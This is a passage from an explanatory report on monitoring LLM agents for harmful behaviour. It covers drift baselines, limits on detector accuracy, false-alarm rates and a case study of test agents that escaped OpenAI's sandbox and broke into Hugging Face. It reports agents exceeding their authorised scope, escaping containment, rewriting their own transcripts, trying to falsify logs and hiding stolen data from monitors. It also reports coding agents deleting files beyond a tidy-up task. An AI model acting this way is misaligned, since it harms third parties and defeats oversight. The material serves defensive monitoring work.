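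If use grows by two calls a day, the total reaches 49 on day 9 and 64 on day 10, so the alarm comes six days earlier than with the frozen mean. If use instead rises to 60 calls a day and stays there, the total grows by 5 a day and passes 50 on day 11. The frozen mean never raises an alarm in this case, because no day is more than 30 calls above it.

The method also works on quantities other than counts. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies it to several streams of surprise scores while an agent is running. However, setting the threshold requires knowing how the measurements vary when nothing is wrong. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that the usual ways of setting it assume this variation follows a known or simple pattern, which is unrealistic for the text that LLMs receive and produce.

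*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a CUSUM rule for monitoring the quality of long conversations on GPT-4o-mini, then applied it unchanged to two other models. The rule detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A different rule detected 11 and 16, but also flagged 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. In ordinary conversations, quality began to decline at the first turn, so there was no stable period to use as a reference. The experiment measured conversations rather than tool use, but it is a good reason to recalibrate thresholds after changing models.

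### Relearning and approval

When a company knows that an agent or its work has changed, it can replace the old baseline instead of waiting for it to adapt. For new model versions, *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that the company suspend the agent, discard its baseline, and build and check a new one before letting the agent return to work. This avoids comparing the new model with the old one's behaviour, but it takes the agent out of service and doesn't help with unannounced updates.

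A less disruptive method is to run the new version on a fixed set of tasks before giving it real work, much as Badertdinov and Golubev did with 110 tasks. The company can then compare the two versions directly and have a baseline for the new one from the start. The tasks need to resemble the agent's real work, since detectors often perform poorly on tasks that were not in their training data.

The company should record changes to prompts and tools as it does model updates. AWS recommends displaying unusual behaviour alongside deployments, so an analyst can check whether the bookkeeping agent's calls doubled an hour after somebody added a tool. The timing is only a clue, because an attacker could act on the same day as an update, or the new tool could be malicious.

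A person can also approve each change to the fixed reference. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) suggests automatic checks that block a model update if it fails set standards, followed by human review. AWS similarly sends behavioural anomalies to people and escalates security anomalies immediately. The reviewer needs examples of the new calls and the tasks they served, because a chart of rising calls can look the same whether the cause is customer growth or theft.

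As with single actions, it probably makes sense to require approval only for riskier changes to the baseline, such as new payees or outside addresses, and to let the baselines for token counts and running times update automatically.

### Agents with little history

Continuous logging can at least find agents that exist too briefly to build a baseline. *Detecting Shadow AI* suggests a rule that flags any program that looks up an LLM provider's address and then starts a command shell. The rule needs no history and could catch a short-lived agent that a periodic scan would miss, but it doesn't show whether the agent is behaving normally.

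A new agent can use a group's baseline, but agents may rarely be similar enough to share one. Badertdinov and Golubev summarised each of 111 combinations of model, agent program and settings with eight measures of behaviour, such as how often it switched between kinds of action. They then matched profiles from one half of the code repositories to profiles from the other half, and found the exact combination 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing. Differences in the tasks may have made matching easier, but the match rate was 90.3% in a smaller test where all 16 combinations did the same tasks.

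Pooling agents that behave differently makes a baseline too insensitive. Suppose half of a group's sessions come from an agent that averages 12.8 calls per session, like GPT-5.6 Sol, and half from one that averages 47.6, like Claude Opus 5. The pooled mean is 30.2, and the standard deviation is at least 17.4. If the first agent made 40 calls in a session, about three times its usual number, its z-score would be under 0.6. Grouping sessions by agent program and effort setting as well as model would make the baseline much more sensitive, but would leave fewer sessions to build it from.

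Pooling also affects how a monitor handles drift. If all fifty copies of the bookkeeping agent start behaving differently on the same day, an update is the likely cause. A change in only one copy deserves attention. Comparing each copy with the others avoids fifty false alarms after an update, but it would miss an attack that reached every copy at once, for example through a compromised tool they all share. The monitor therefore also needs to compare the whole group with a fixed reference.

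If no suitable group exists, the company has to judge a short-lived agent mainly against its task, and can limit the agent's access to what that task requires.

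## Which harmful actions look normal to a monitor?

A harmful action looks normal to a monitor when it leaves the same record as ordinary work. If a bookkeeping agent emails the March total to a thief instead of a colleague, the packets still go to the company's mail service and are about the same size. A better detector couldn't distinguish the two emails from that record. The company would need to record something else, such as the recipient's address.

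Most cases are less extreme. Harmful and harmless sessions often leave the same kinds of record but in different proportions, and the size of that difference limits how well any detector can tell them apart.

### The limit on any detector

Suppose a monitor records only what kind of address the agent emails in each session. These figures are invented:

| Recipient | Harmless sessions | Harmful sessions | Difference |
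|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues only | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| A known outside address | 25% | 30% | 5 points |
| A new outside address | 5% | 30% | 25 points |

The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. For categories like these, it is half the sum of the absolute differences, here (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.25)/2 = 0.30. The distance is 0 if harmful and harmless sessions have identical distributions, and 1 if they never fall into the same category.

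A detector's recall minus its false positive rate can't exceed this distance. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) describes how researchers applied this bound to detectors of AI-written text in 2023, and it holds for agent monitors too. If *P*(*x*) is the share of harmful sessions with record *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the share of harmless ones, then:

recall − false positive rate ≤ ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

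Each category the detector flags adds its share of harmful sessions to recall and its share of harmless ones to the false positive rate. The gap between the two rates is therefore widest when the detector flags every category that is more common in harmful sessions and no others. In the example, these are the two kinds of outside address. Flagging both gives a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 30%, and the difference of 30 points equals the distance. Flagging only new addresses gives 30% and 5%, a difference of 25 points.

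If the company can accept a false positive rate of at most 5%, the bound limits recall to at most 35%. The highest recall the company can achieve from this record is 30%.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states the same limit in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless sessions that the detector lets through. Balanced accuracy can be at most ½ plus half the distance, or 65% in the example. The limit applies to any detector that uses only this record, however intelligent it is.

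Repeated observations can help if the distance between normal and harmful behaviour is above zero. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* cites a result that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/*δ*² independent samples at a distance of *δ*. Ignoring a constant factor, that is roughly 11 samples at a distance of 0.30 and 400 at 0.05. A monitor could therefore detect misbehaviour by an agent with stolen credentials with fair confidence after a few dozen sessions, but a theft completed in one session provides only one sample.

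### When the detector is at fault

A detector may get a low score because it uses the record badly, even if the record contains the necessary information. Xu tested this with a simulated assistant that holds data on many customers. A user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the monitor has to decide whether the assistant's answer came from another customer's file.

In the hardest version, a coin toss decided which of two equally plausible values belonged to the user. The distance was therefore zero, so no monitor could do better than chance, and none of the nine LLM monitors did. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. The distance was 1, and a 20-line program that checked the value's type scored 100%, while the LLMs averaged 60.9%.

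Telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%, so a large part of the problem was a lack of instructions. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and current models may need less instruction.

The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' ANT benchmark, where some methods found most of the harmful sessions and others found few in the same traffic. If every known detector fails, the harmful sessions may closely resemble normal ones, or nobody may have found the feature that separates them yet.

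### Mimicry, and activity that is only unusual

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) introduced the term "mimicry attack" for an intrusion disguised so that an anomaly detector accepts it as normal. Mimicry makes the distribution of harmful records more like that of harmless ones, which shrinks the distance in the bound. Retraining the detector on the same features can't restore that distance. Harmful activity that grows slowly can also come to look normal, because a rolling baseline shifts with it.

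Some features of a harmful action are easier to disguise than others. The size and time of a fraudulent payment don't affect whether the fraud works, but the money has to reach the thief. A check on the destination account is therefore harder to defeat than a check on the time of day.

Harmful actions can also look normal when no one tries to disguise them. An agent following an injected instruction can usually use only the tools it already has, and an agent that misunderstands its task uses the same tools as it would otherwise.

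The opposite mistake is to treat everything unusual as harmful. Sommer and Paxson (2010) argued in *Outside the Closed World* that unusual network activity isn't necessarily an attack. The bookkeeping agent's first call to a currency converter, for example, was unusual but harmless.

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested whether monitors could tell damaging changes from harmless ones. They had coding agents write programs for five kinds of task, including arcade games and running a simulated web service. They then ran the programs without the agents while changing the programs' surroundings. Some changes made a program lose more than half its performance, which the researchers counted as failure, and others did little harm.

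One of their monitors learned the usual range of many measurements from 20 normal runs of each program. In two arcade games and the web service, it missed 0–18% of the failures and raised alarms in at most 3% of unchanged runs. But it also raised alarms in 52–69% of the cases where something had changed and the program still worked, so it detected change well but was poor at telling whether the change had broken the program. A security monitor that learns only from normal sessions has the same difficulty, although the failures in these tests weren't attacks.

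### What each record leaves out

Each row of the table gives two possible actions, by the bookkeeping agent or a coding agent, that can leave the same record.

| Record | Harmless action | Harmful action | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | Emailing the total to Dana | Emailing it to a thief through the same mail service | The recipient's address |
| Tool-call log | Running a script that adds up invoices | Running an altered script of the same name that also uploads them | The script's network connections |
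| Operating-system events | Writing a script that analyses data | Writing a malicious script | The text of the script |
| Task and actions, read by an LLM judge | Paying a supplier's new account | Paying a thief's account named on a forged invoice | Bank details confirmed with the supplier |

Packets don't show the meaning of what they carry, which is why several methods in ANT missed every case of malicious coding. Packet records may also have gaps, as any record can. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, for example, a detector that scanned the machines themselves found an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three.

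Tool-call logs contain much more meaning, but they omit whatever happens outside the recorded tools and can omit part of a recorded call. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows an agent queried a database but not what it asked for or received. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent broke the rule. Recording more events without that field doesn't help.

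Leaving steps out of a log can be as serious as leaving out fields. In another of their examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the email and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the policy.

A detector may miss an attack even when the log includes every argument. Zavrak's content detector missed most of the attacks that changed only a tool's arguments, although the altered text was in the record.

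A judge that compares an agent's actions with its task needs an accurate account of the task, but users rarely list what the agent must leave alone. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested this on harmless requests with no attacker. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and `.env.old`, which looks old but is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents in the example completed the task but also deleted that file.

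Deleting files fits a request to tidy up, so a judge could object to this deletion only by inferring a limit that the user never mentioned, which the agents failed to do. Qu and colleagues tested Claude Code on a set of matched scenarios. It overstepped in none of them when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when they removed only that statement. A clear description of the task can therefore prevent some harm as well as make it easier to detect.

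The text an LLM judge reads may also influence its verdict. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that even a tool's description can contain instructions.

Sometimes the decisive fact isn't in any of these records yet. *The Agent Knew* (2026) considers two situations in which the agent reads the same text and takes the same steps until it comes across a fact that makes an action unauthorised in one of them. Before that point, every monitor has an AUROC of 0.5 for telling the situations apart, even one with access to all the model's internal activations. If a supplier's account was frozen this morning and nothing the agent has read mentions it, no analysis of the session will reveal that paying the supplier is a mistake.

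### Adding an independent observation point

A second record helps only if it contains something that the first doesn't. A count of tool calls adds nothing to a complete tool-call log, because anyone could calculate it from the log. Keeping both packets and request logs does help, because a request log doesn't contain the traffic of a script the agent started, and encrypted packets don't contain the readable text of a request.

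Comparing two records can reveal harm that neither shows alone. Suppose an agent uploads a report in half its harmless sessions, and both the tool-call log and the network record show each upload. In half the harmful sessions, the log shows an upload that never happened. In the other half, an upload happens but is missing from the log. Uploads then appear in half the logs and half the network records for both harmless and harmful sessions, so each record alone has a distance of 0. Together they have a distance of 1, because they disagree in every harmful session and no harmless one. Real records won't separate sessions this neatly, but a disagreement between them can still be strong evidence of harm.

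This works only if the agent can't change both records. *Ring-0 by Default* notes that the program under audit writes the agent's transcript, in files that the agent's tools can modify. Two of the three command-line agents in its tests rewrote their transcripts when they ran in "bypass" mode. An operating system's audit log doesn't have this weakness, because the kernel writes it.

Qu and colleagues needed several observation points to measure overstepping reliably. They recorded shell commands, but an agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files bypass the shell, so they also recorded the agent's event stream and compared the files before and after each run.

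Adding observation points means more software to maintain and more private data to protect. Some information is still unavailable. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that commercial model providers hide part of their servers' state. If the agent makes an approved payment to the wrong account, every observation point may record the same ordinary payment.

A company can also create new evidence by running a request twice. In Xu's experiment, the monitor could repeat a request after changing the other customers' data. If the answer changed too, it had probably come from that data. The LLM monitors scored 90.0% with this second run and a rule for comparing the answers, but 50.4% when they only imagined the second run.

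Deciding what to compare is difficult because an LLM's wording varies from run to run. Comparing just the requested detail found 99.7% of leaks in that detail, but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Comparing the whole answer found 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but flagged 75.7% of harmless answers. The extra run also takes time and costs money, and an agent that makes payments would need a safe copy of its environment to repeat them in.

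### Limiting what the agent can do

Limits on an agent's actions can reduce harm that no monitor detects. If the bookkeeping agent can pay only approved suppliers, up to a fixed amount, a forged invoice can't cause it to pay anyone else, even if the session looks normal.

Qu and colleagues' results suggest that the agent program matters at least as much as the model. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The more permissive Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4–27.7%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in every program, the rate still ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%. The programs differ in other ways too, so asking permission may not explain the whole gap.

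Every limit also blocks some legitimate work or takes up somebody's time. The bookkeeping agent couldn't pay a new supplier until a person had approved the supplier. The limits still wouldn't stop the agent from paying an approved supplier twice, or from including confidential figures in an email it is allowed to send.

### Checking the outcome

Another approach is to check what changed during a run. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes recording the state of a chosen set of objects before and after the run, then comparing any changes with the log of irreversible actions that someone approved and the agent program carried out. Every change must match a log entry, and vice versa.

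If a payment appears on the statement but not in the log, the agent may have bypassed the approval step. If it appears only in the log, the entry may be false or the payment may have failed. A payment to a supplier other than the one logged leaves an unmatched entry in both records.

The comparison uses only the type of action and its target. A payment of the wrong amount to the right supplier could pass, unless the company also compared amounts. A harmful payment that someone approved by mistake would pass too. The check would also miss leaked information if the agent only read a file and nothing in the chosen set changed. If other people edit the same records during the run, their changes will cause false alarms.

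Cao and colleagues tested a simpler outcome check, which raised an alarm when a program's successes fell below half the usual number. In the two arcade games and the web service, it missed 7–9% of failures and raised alarms in at most 11% of the cases where the program still worked after a change. It did much better than the monitor that flagged unusual measurements, but it had an advantage because it closely resembled the researchers' definition of failure.

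The check needs a visible measure of success, which isn't always available. One task was to compile a daily report, and the program couldn't observe whether the report was correct. The checks that Codex wrote for new versions of this program missed 95% of failures. When told that only these checks would call it back to make repairs, Codex wrote programs that compared the answers to independent queries, and they missed none. Checks written by three open models given the same explanation still missed 84–100%.

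Codex's earlier checks often failed because they covered too little. In one game, a submarine rescues divers, and a program checked that the number on board increased when the submarine reached a diver. After a change, the divers swam away and the submarine never reached one, so the check never ran and raised no alarm when rescues fell to zero.

An outcome check may also come too late to recover the money or the leaked file. For irreversible actions, *The Agent Knew* recommends fetching the decisive fact before the agent acts. For example, the bookkeeping system could look up a supplier's confirmed bank details before each payment. This slows every payment slightly and depends on an accurate list that the agent can't edit. Someone must also know in advance which fact will be decisive.

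## How many alarms are false, and does combining sources help?

When harmful sessions are rare, most alarms are false, even if the detector did very well in tests. A second source of evidence can remove many false alarms, but it helps much less if both sources tend to be wrong about the same sessions.

### The base-rate problem

The base rate is the share of all sessions that are harmful. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) warned against judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare attacks are. He argued that the false positive rate limits an intrusion detector's usefulness more than recall does.

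TraceAegis checks tool calls against rules learned from past sessions. Its best result on the clinic agent came with DeepSeek-V3, for which Liu and colleagues measured 96.3% recall (289 of 300 abnormal sessions) and 96.7% precision. They don't give a false positive rate, but the published scores imply about 10 false alarms in about 300 harmless sessions, or 3.3%.

Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 sessions are harmful. A detector with these rates would raise about 96 true alarms and 3,300 false ones, so its precision would be 2.8%. The table shows how the same detector's precision changes with the base rate.

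| Harmful sessions | True alarms per 100,000 sessions | False alarms per 100,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (as in the test) | 48,167 | 1,667 | 96.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,633 | 3,000 | 76% |
| 1 in 100 | 963 | 3,300 | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96 | 3,330 | 2.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 3,333 | 0.3% |

A company will rarely know exactly which row applies to it, because it would have to count the harmful sessions that its detector missed.

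At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, better recall would barely improve precision. Finding all 100 harmful sessions would raise it only from 2.8% to 2.9%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

A test with 300 harmless sessions is too small to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Ten false alarms in 300 sessions are consistent with a true rate of about 1.8% to 6%, which would put precision between 5% and 1.6%. Even with no false alarms in 300 sessions, the true rate could be as high as about 1%. A test would need about 3,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm to make us fairly confident that the rate was below 0.1%.

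A false positive rate means little unless the researchers say whether it refers to calls, sessions or days. If the detector's 3.3% rate applied to each tool call instead of each session, a harmless session with five calls would have about a 16% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

### What a second signal adds

The effect of a second signal is easiest to calculate with odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a session is harmful are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. An alarm changes them as follows:

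odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × recall / false positive rate

In the TraceAegis figures, recall is about 29 times the false positive rate, so one alarm raises the odds from 1:999 to 29:999, a precision of 2.8%. A second, fully independent alarm of equal strength multiplies the odds by 29 again, to 841:999, which raises precision to about 46%.

Two detectors are independent here only if, among harmless sessions, a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other any more likely, and the same holds for true alarms among harmful sessions. The table shows what happens with 100 harmful and 99,900 harmless sessions, including a case where they are not independent.

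| When the company investigates | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector raises an alarm | 96 | 3,330 | 2.8% |
| Either of two independent detectors does | Almost 100 | 6,549 | 1.5% |
| Both independent detectors do | 93 | 111 | 46% |
| Both do, but the second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 93 | 999 | 8.5% |

Investigating only when both alarms fire misses about three more harmful sessions but removes 97% of the false alarms. Investigating when either fires catches nearly all harmful sessions but doubles the length of the queue. A company might reasonably require both alarms for most work, but investigate on either one before an agent makes a large payment.

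A detector that needs little compute could run on all 100,000 sessions, and an LLM judge could then read only the 3,400 or so that it flagged. This gives the same result as requiring both alarms, with a small fraction of the compute needed to judge every session.

### Why real signals overlap

The last row of the table is closer to what a company should expect, although the 30% is invented. Two detectors often raise a false alarm for the same reason, even when they use separate records. For example, when the bookkeeping agent first uses a currency converter, which is harmless, a baseline of tool calls flags a new tool and a network monitor flags a new destination.

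Detectors can also share mistakes because they were trained on the same sessions or use the same LLM as a judge. Keeping records where the agent can't alter them protects the evidence from tampering, but it doesn't prevent these shared mistakes, since an accurate record of an unusual but legitimate action can still set off a false alarm.

Repeated alarms about one agent can also share a cause. At a false-alarm rate of 3.3%, a harmless agent that runs 50 sessions a week would set off fewer than two alarms a week on average. If the alarms were independent, ten or more would occur in about one week in 200,000, so they would be very strong evidence of a problem. But an agent that someone has just given an unusual job may set off an alarm in every session, and ten alarms might then be little more evidence of a problem than one.

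Signals that are too weak to justify an alarm can still be useful in combination. If a feature is five times as common in harmful sessions as in harmless ones, its presence raises the precision of a TraceAegis-style alarm from 2.8% to about 13%, again assuming independence. Elastic, a security vendor, lists several weak signals of attacks by AI agents, including repeating commands that have already succeeded, which ordinary agents also do when they lose track of their work. It recommends using these signals as context for other alarms, not as reasons to block anything.

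Elastic also argues that a fast-moving agent can set off so many alarms that analysts need software to combine alarms from individual machines, server clusters and cloud accounts. Elastic sells such software. Its demonstration used public information and mock data, and it did not report how many harmless events the software would wrongly link together as an attack.

### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

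Snowflake has published a rare count of what people found when they reviewed a detector's alarms on real work. The detector uses a log to reconstruct the order of an agent's goals, actions and results, and mainly looks for people using agents for cyberattacks or other unauthorised activity. Snowflake ran it on a fixed sample of its own internal data and reviewed 610 flagged sessions.

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
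|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detections | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detections | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needed more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore at least 3.4%, and would be 8.0% if all 28 unresolved sessions were harmful. The lower figure is close to the 2.8% calculated for TraceAegis only by coincidence, because that calculation used an invented base rate.

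Most of the false alarms came from work that involves the same steps as an attack, such as reviewing security, checking permissions and fixing faults in a computing environment. The model's confidence poorly predicted which alarms were real, so reviewers had to find out who had asked for the work, whether that person had permission and what the agent had done.

An authorisation record could be a good second signal, because it doesn't depend on whether the commands look dangerous. If one had cleared 90% of the 561 authorised sessions and none of the 21 confirmed ones, about 56 false alarms would have remained, and precision (leaving out the unresolved sessions) would have been 27%. This is only an illustration. A real record would sometimes be missing or out of date, and it wouldn't help if an authorised person misused their access.

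Snowflake warns against treating its results as the detector's accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions for review, the reviewers applied a conservative standard, and some cases remained open. Snowflake also doesn't say how many sessions the detector examined in total or how many harmful ones it missed, so readers can't calculate a false positive rate or recall. The 21 confirmed cases include attempts that other controls had blocked, so not all of them were successful attacks.

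Snowflake also mentions an accuracy of 98.2% using faster models. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of sessions should have raised an alarm. If the share were 1 in 1,000, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

### How long does it take to investigate an alarm?

At ten minutes each, dismissing the 3,300 false alarms in the earlier example would take one analyst 550 hours, or nearly 14 weeks of full-time work.

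A real investigation can take much longer. In November 2026 the security company Abnormal AI published a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. According to Help Net Security, just over half said their organisation typically took at least four hours from detecting a behavioural anomaly to finishing the investigation and any repairs. The question covered all anomalies, not only those involving AI agents, and analysts probably dismiss obvious false alarms much faster. Respondents named false positives among the main obstacles to using baselines more widely.

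Nearly half of respondents said their organisation was not at all effective at building and maintaining baselines for AI agents, while about two in five said it was very or extremely effective. Some may have been thinking of agents that do one scheduled job and others of general-purpose agents, but the published figures don't separate the two.

Other answers suggest that organisations may overestimate their ability to detect unusual behaviour. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect it in non-human identities than in people, yet only about half kept baselines for AI agents, compared with 76.2% for people's sign-ins. IT Brew also reports that 87% said their use of baselines in general was mostly or comprehensively in place. An Abnormal AI executive told the outlet that many organisations don't have a good inventory of their agents. Without one, an organisation can't know how many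 of its agents lack a baseline.

Abnormal AI sells behavioural security software, so it benefits if companies believe they need better baselines. The survey also asked people to rate their own organisations and didn't test whether those organisations could detect anything. The survey is reasonable evidence of what security teams find difficult, but weak evidence of how well their monitoring works.

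### The Hugging Face intrusion

AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026 after escaping from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026), who took part in an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research. The case is relevant to combining sources because OpenAI and Hugging Face each held a different record of the same agents.

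| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | An alert reported scanning of the internal network; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a server for software packages; they rebuilt it and resumed testing | |
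| 9–13 July | Staff did not detect the agents' renewed activity | Several security tools produced signals; staff cut the agents' network access |
| 16–17 July | Staff asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data | The company disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual use of internal accounts; staff began stopping the tests | |
| 20–21 July | Staff linked the agents to the intrusion, and the company disclosed their role | Staff confirmed that details from the two investigations matched |

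### What Hugging Face had to work with

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its detection system uses an LLM to sort through security signals from its own machines, and correlating those signals exposed an intrusion by LLM agents. Hugging Face had no access to the agents' LLM requests, so it couldn't compare their actions with their task. Three days after the intrusion ended, it still didn't know which model was behind it.

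The company could detect the agents without knowing anything about them because it knew how its own servers should behave. A server that processes datasets does not need to collect passwords for other systems, whatever the purpose of the program controlling it. A baseline for the system under attack can therefore work even if the agent is new and belongs to someone else.

Detection was still slower than it could have been. Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of security produced signals during the attack, but nobody prioritised them highly enough to connect them in time. Much of the intrusion happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a member of staff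 within minutes on any day.

The agents also encoded much of the data they moved, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys that investigators later recovered, according to noze. They communicated through ordinary public services, which noze notes have good reputations, so a monitor that only looks for suspicious destinations would have been unlikely to raise an alarm.

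Investigators eventually reconstructed about 17,600 actions, but Hugging Face may not have had a record of all of them during the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it recovered agent logs from an outside service and matched them with its own.

Hugging Face used LLMs for much of this work and says it took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. A company that relies on an LLM to investigate alarms should check in advance that the model will accept real attack data.

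### What OpenAI had, and why it acted late

OpenAI had far better evidence of what the agents were trying to do, including their written reasoning, messages and tool calls. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent writes that it is attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this may be outside the intended scope. An LLM judge could easily have recognised a problem from that sentence, but OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on these tests.

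Even so, OpenAI's staff knew of several warning signs before the intrusion. The alerts on 27 June and 5 July were not false alarms. In June, responders correctly traced the network scanning to a test of hacking ability and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In July, the people in charge of the response did not understand why the message board mattered, although another team had noticed it in May.

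OpenAI's technical report on the incident doesn't explain the June decision in detail. One possible reason is that almost any alarm that looks like an attack can be explained as a harmless part of a hacking test. Security staff who mostly deal with false alarms may also get used to looking for such explanations. Snowflake's reviewers also had to separate authorised security work from misuse, but OpenAI's agents had gone beyond the work they were authorised to do, so knowing that a task is legitimate isn't enough to clear everything an agent does during it.

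OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the technical report. OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests on 19 July, about five and a half hours after that day's first alert and six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion into its own systems.

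### Would the missing safeguards have helped?

These tests lacked several safeguards that OpenAI's ordinary products have, including filters for dangerous hacking requests, instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky tool calls before they run. OpenAI turned off the filters so that refusals wouldn't interfere with measuring the model's hacking ability.

This is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks requests, but a much weaker reason to go without a monitor that only raises alarms. Such a monitor could have read the agents' reasoning without changing a test's result, unless somebody decided to stop the test.

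OpenAI has since tried some of these safeguards on records of the incident. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Both results are plausible, but they probably overstate how well the safeguards would have worked in July, because OpenAI improved the monitor's recall for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. Neither result includes a false positive rate. OpenAI used its monitors to review millions of past runs, and even a 0.1% false positive rate would produce 1,000 false alarms for every million harmless runs.

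An earlier alert might not have been enough either, since staff had already received one on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI therefore now expects responders to the most serious alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would probably have stopped the test in June if the alert had counted as serious enough.

The 30-minute deadline is strict. Many organisations in Abnormal AI's survey needed four hours or more, though that time includes repairs. Speed matters because the agents went from their first commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. But the deadline is only practical if false alarms are fairly rare. If a monitor produced 35 false alarms for every real one, staff would either interrupt much legitimate work or start clearing alarms too quickly.

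### How the two records fitted together

Neither company could explain the whole incident from its own records. Hugging Face had found an intrusion by unknown agents. OpenAI had found misbehaving agents on 19 July but at first had no sign that they were connected to Hugging Face.

The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside account that the agents had used to store files. These matches were much stronger evidence than two ordinary anomaly alarms, because two harmless events may well look unusual at the same time but are extremely unlikely to involve the same stolen credentials and outside account.

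OpenAI's report recommends several independent security controls, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once. A shared weakness can undermine that independence. In the incident, on 19 July, the agents read hundreds of stored passwords and keys, including some for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI found that agents had tried to falsify their records during tests, but it found no attempt that changed the logs its monitors received. Even so, separate monitors should have separate credentials, stored where the agents can't reach them.

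The two companies might have made the connection sooner if they had compared specific details. Hugging Face's public notice of 16 July listed no accounts or server names that another company could search for in its own logs. OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about their own data. The match came only after OpenAI's alert on 19 July led them to the agents' files.
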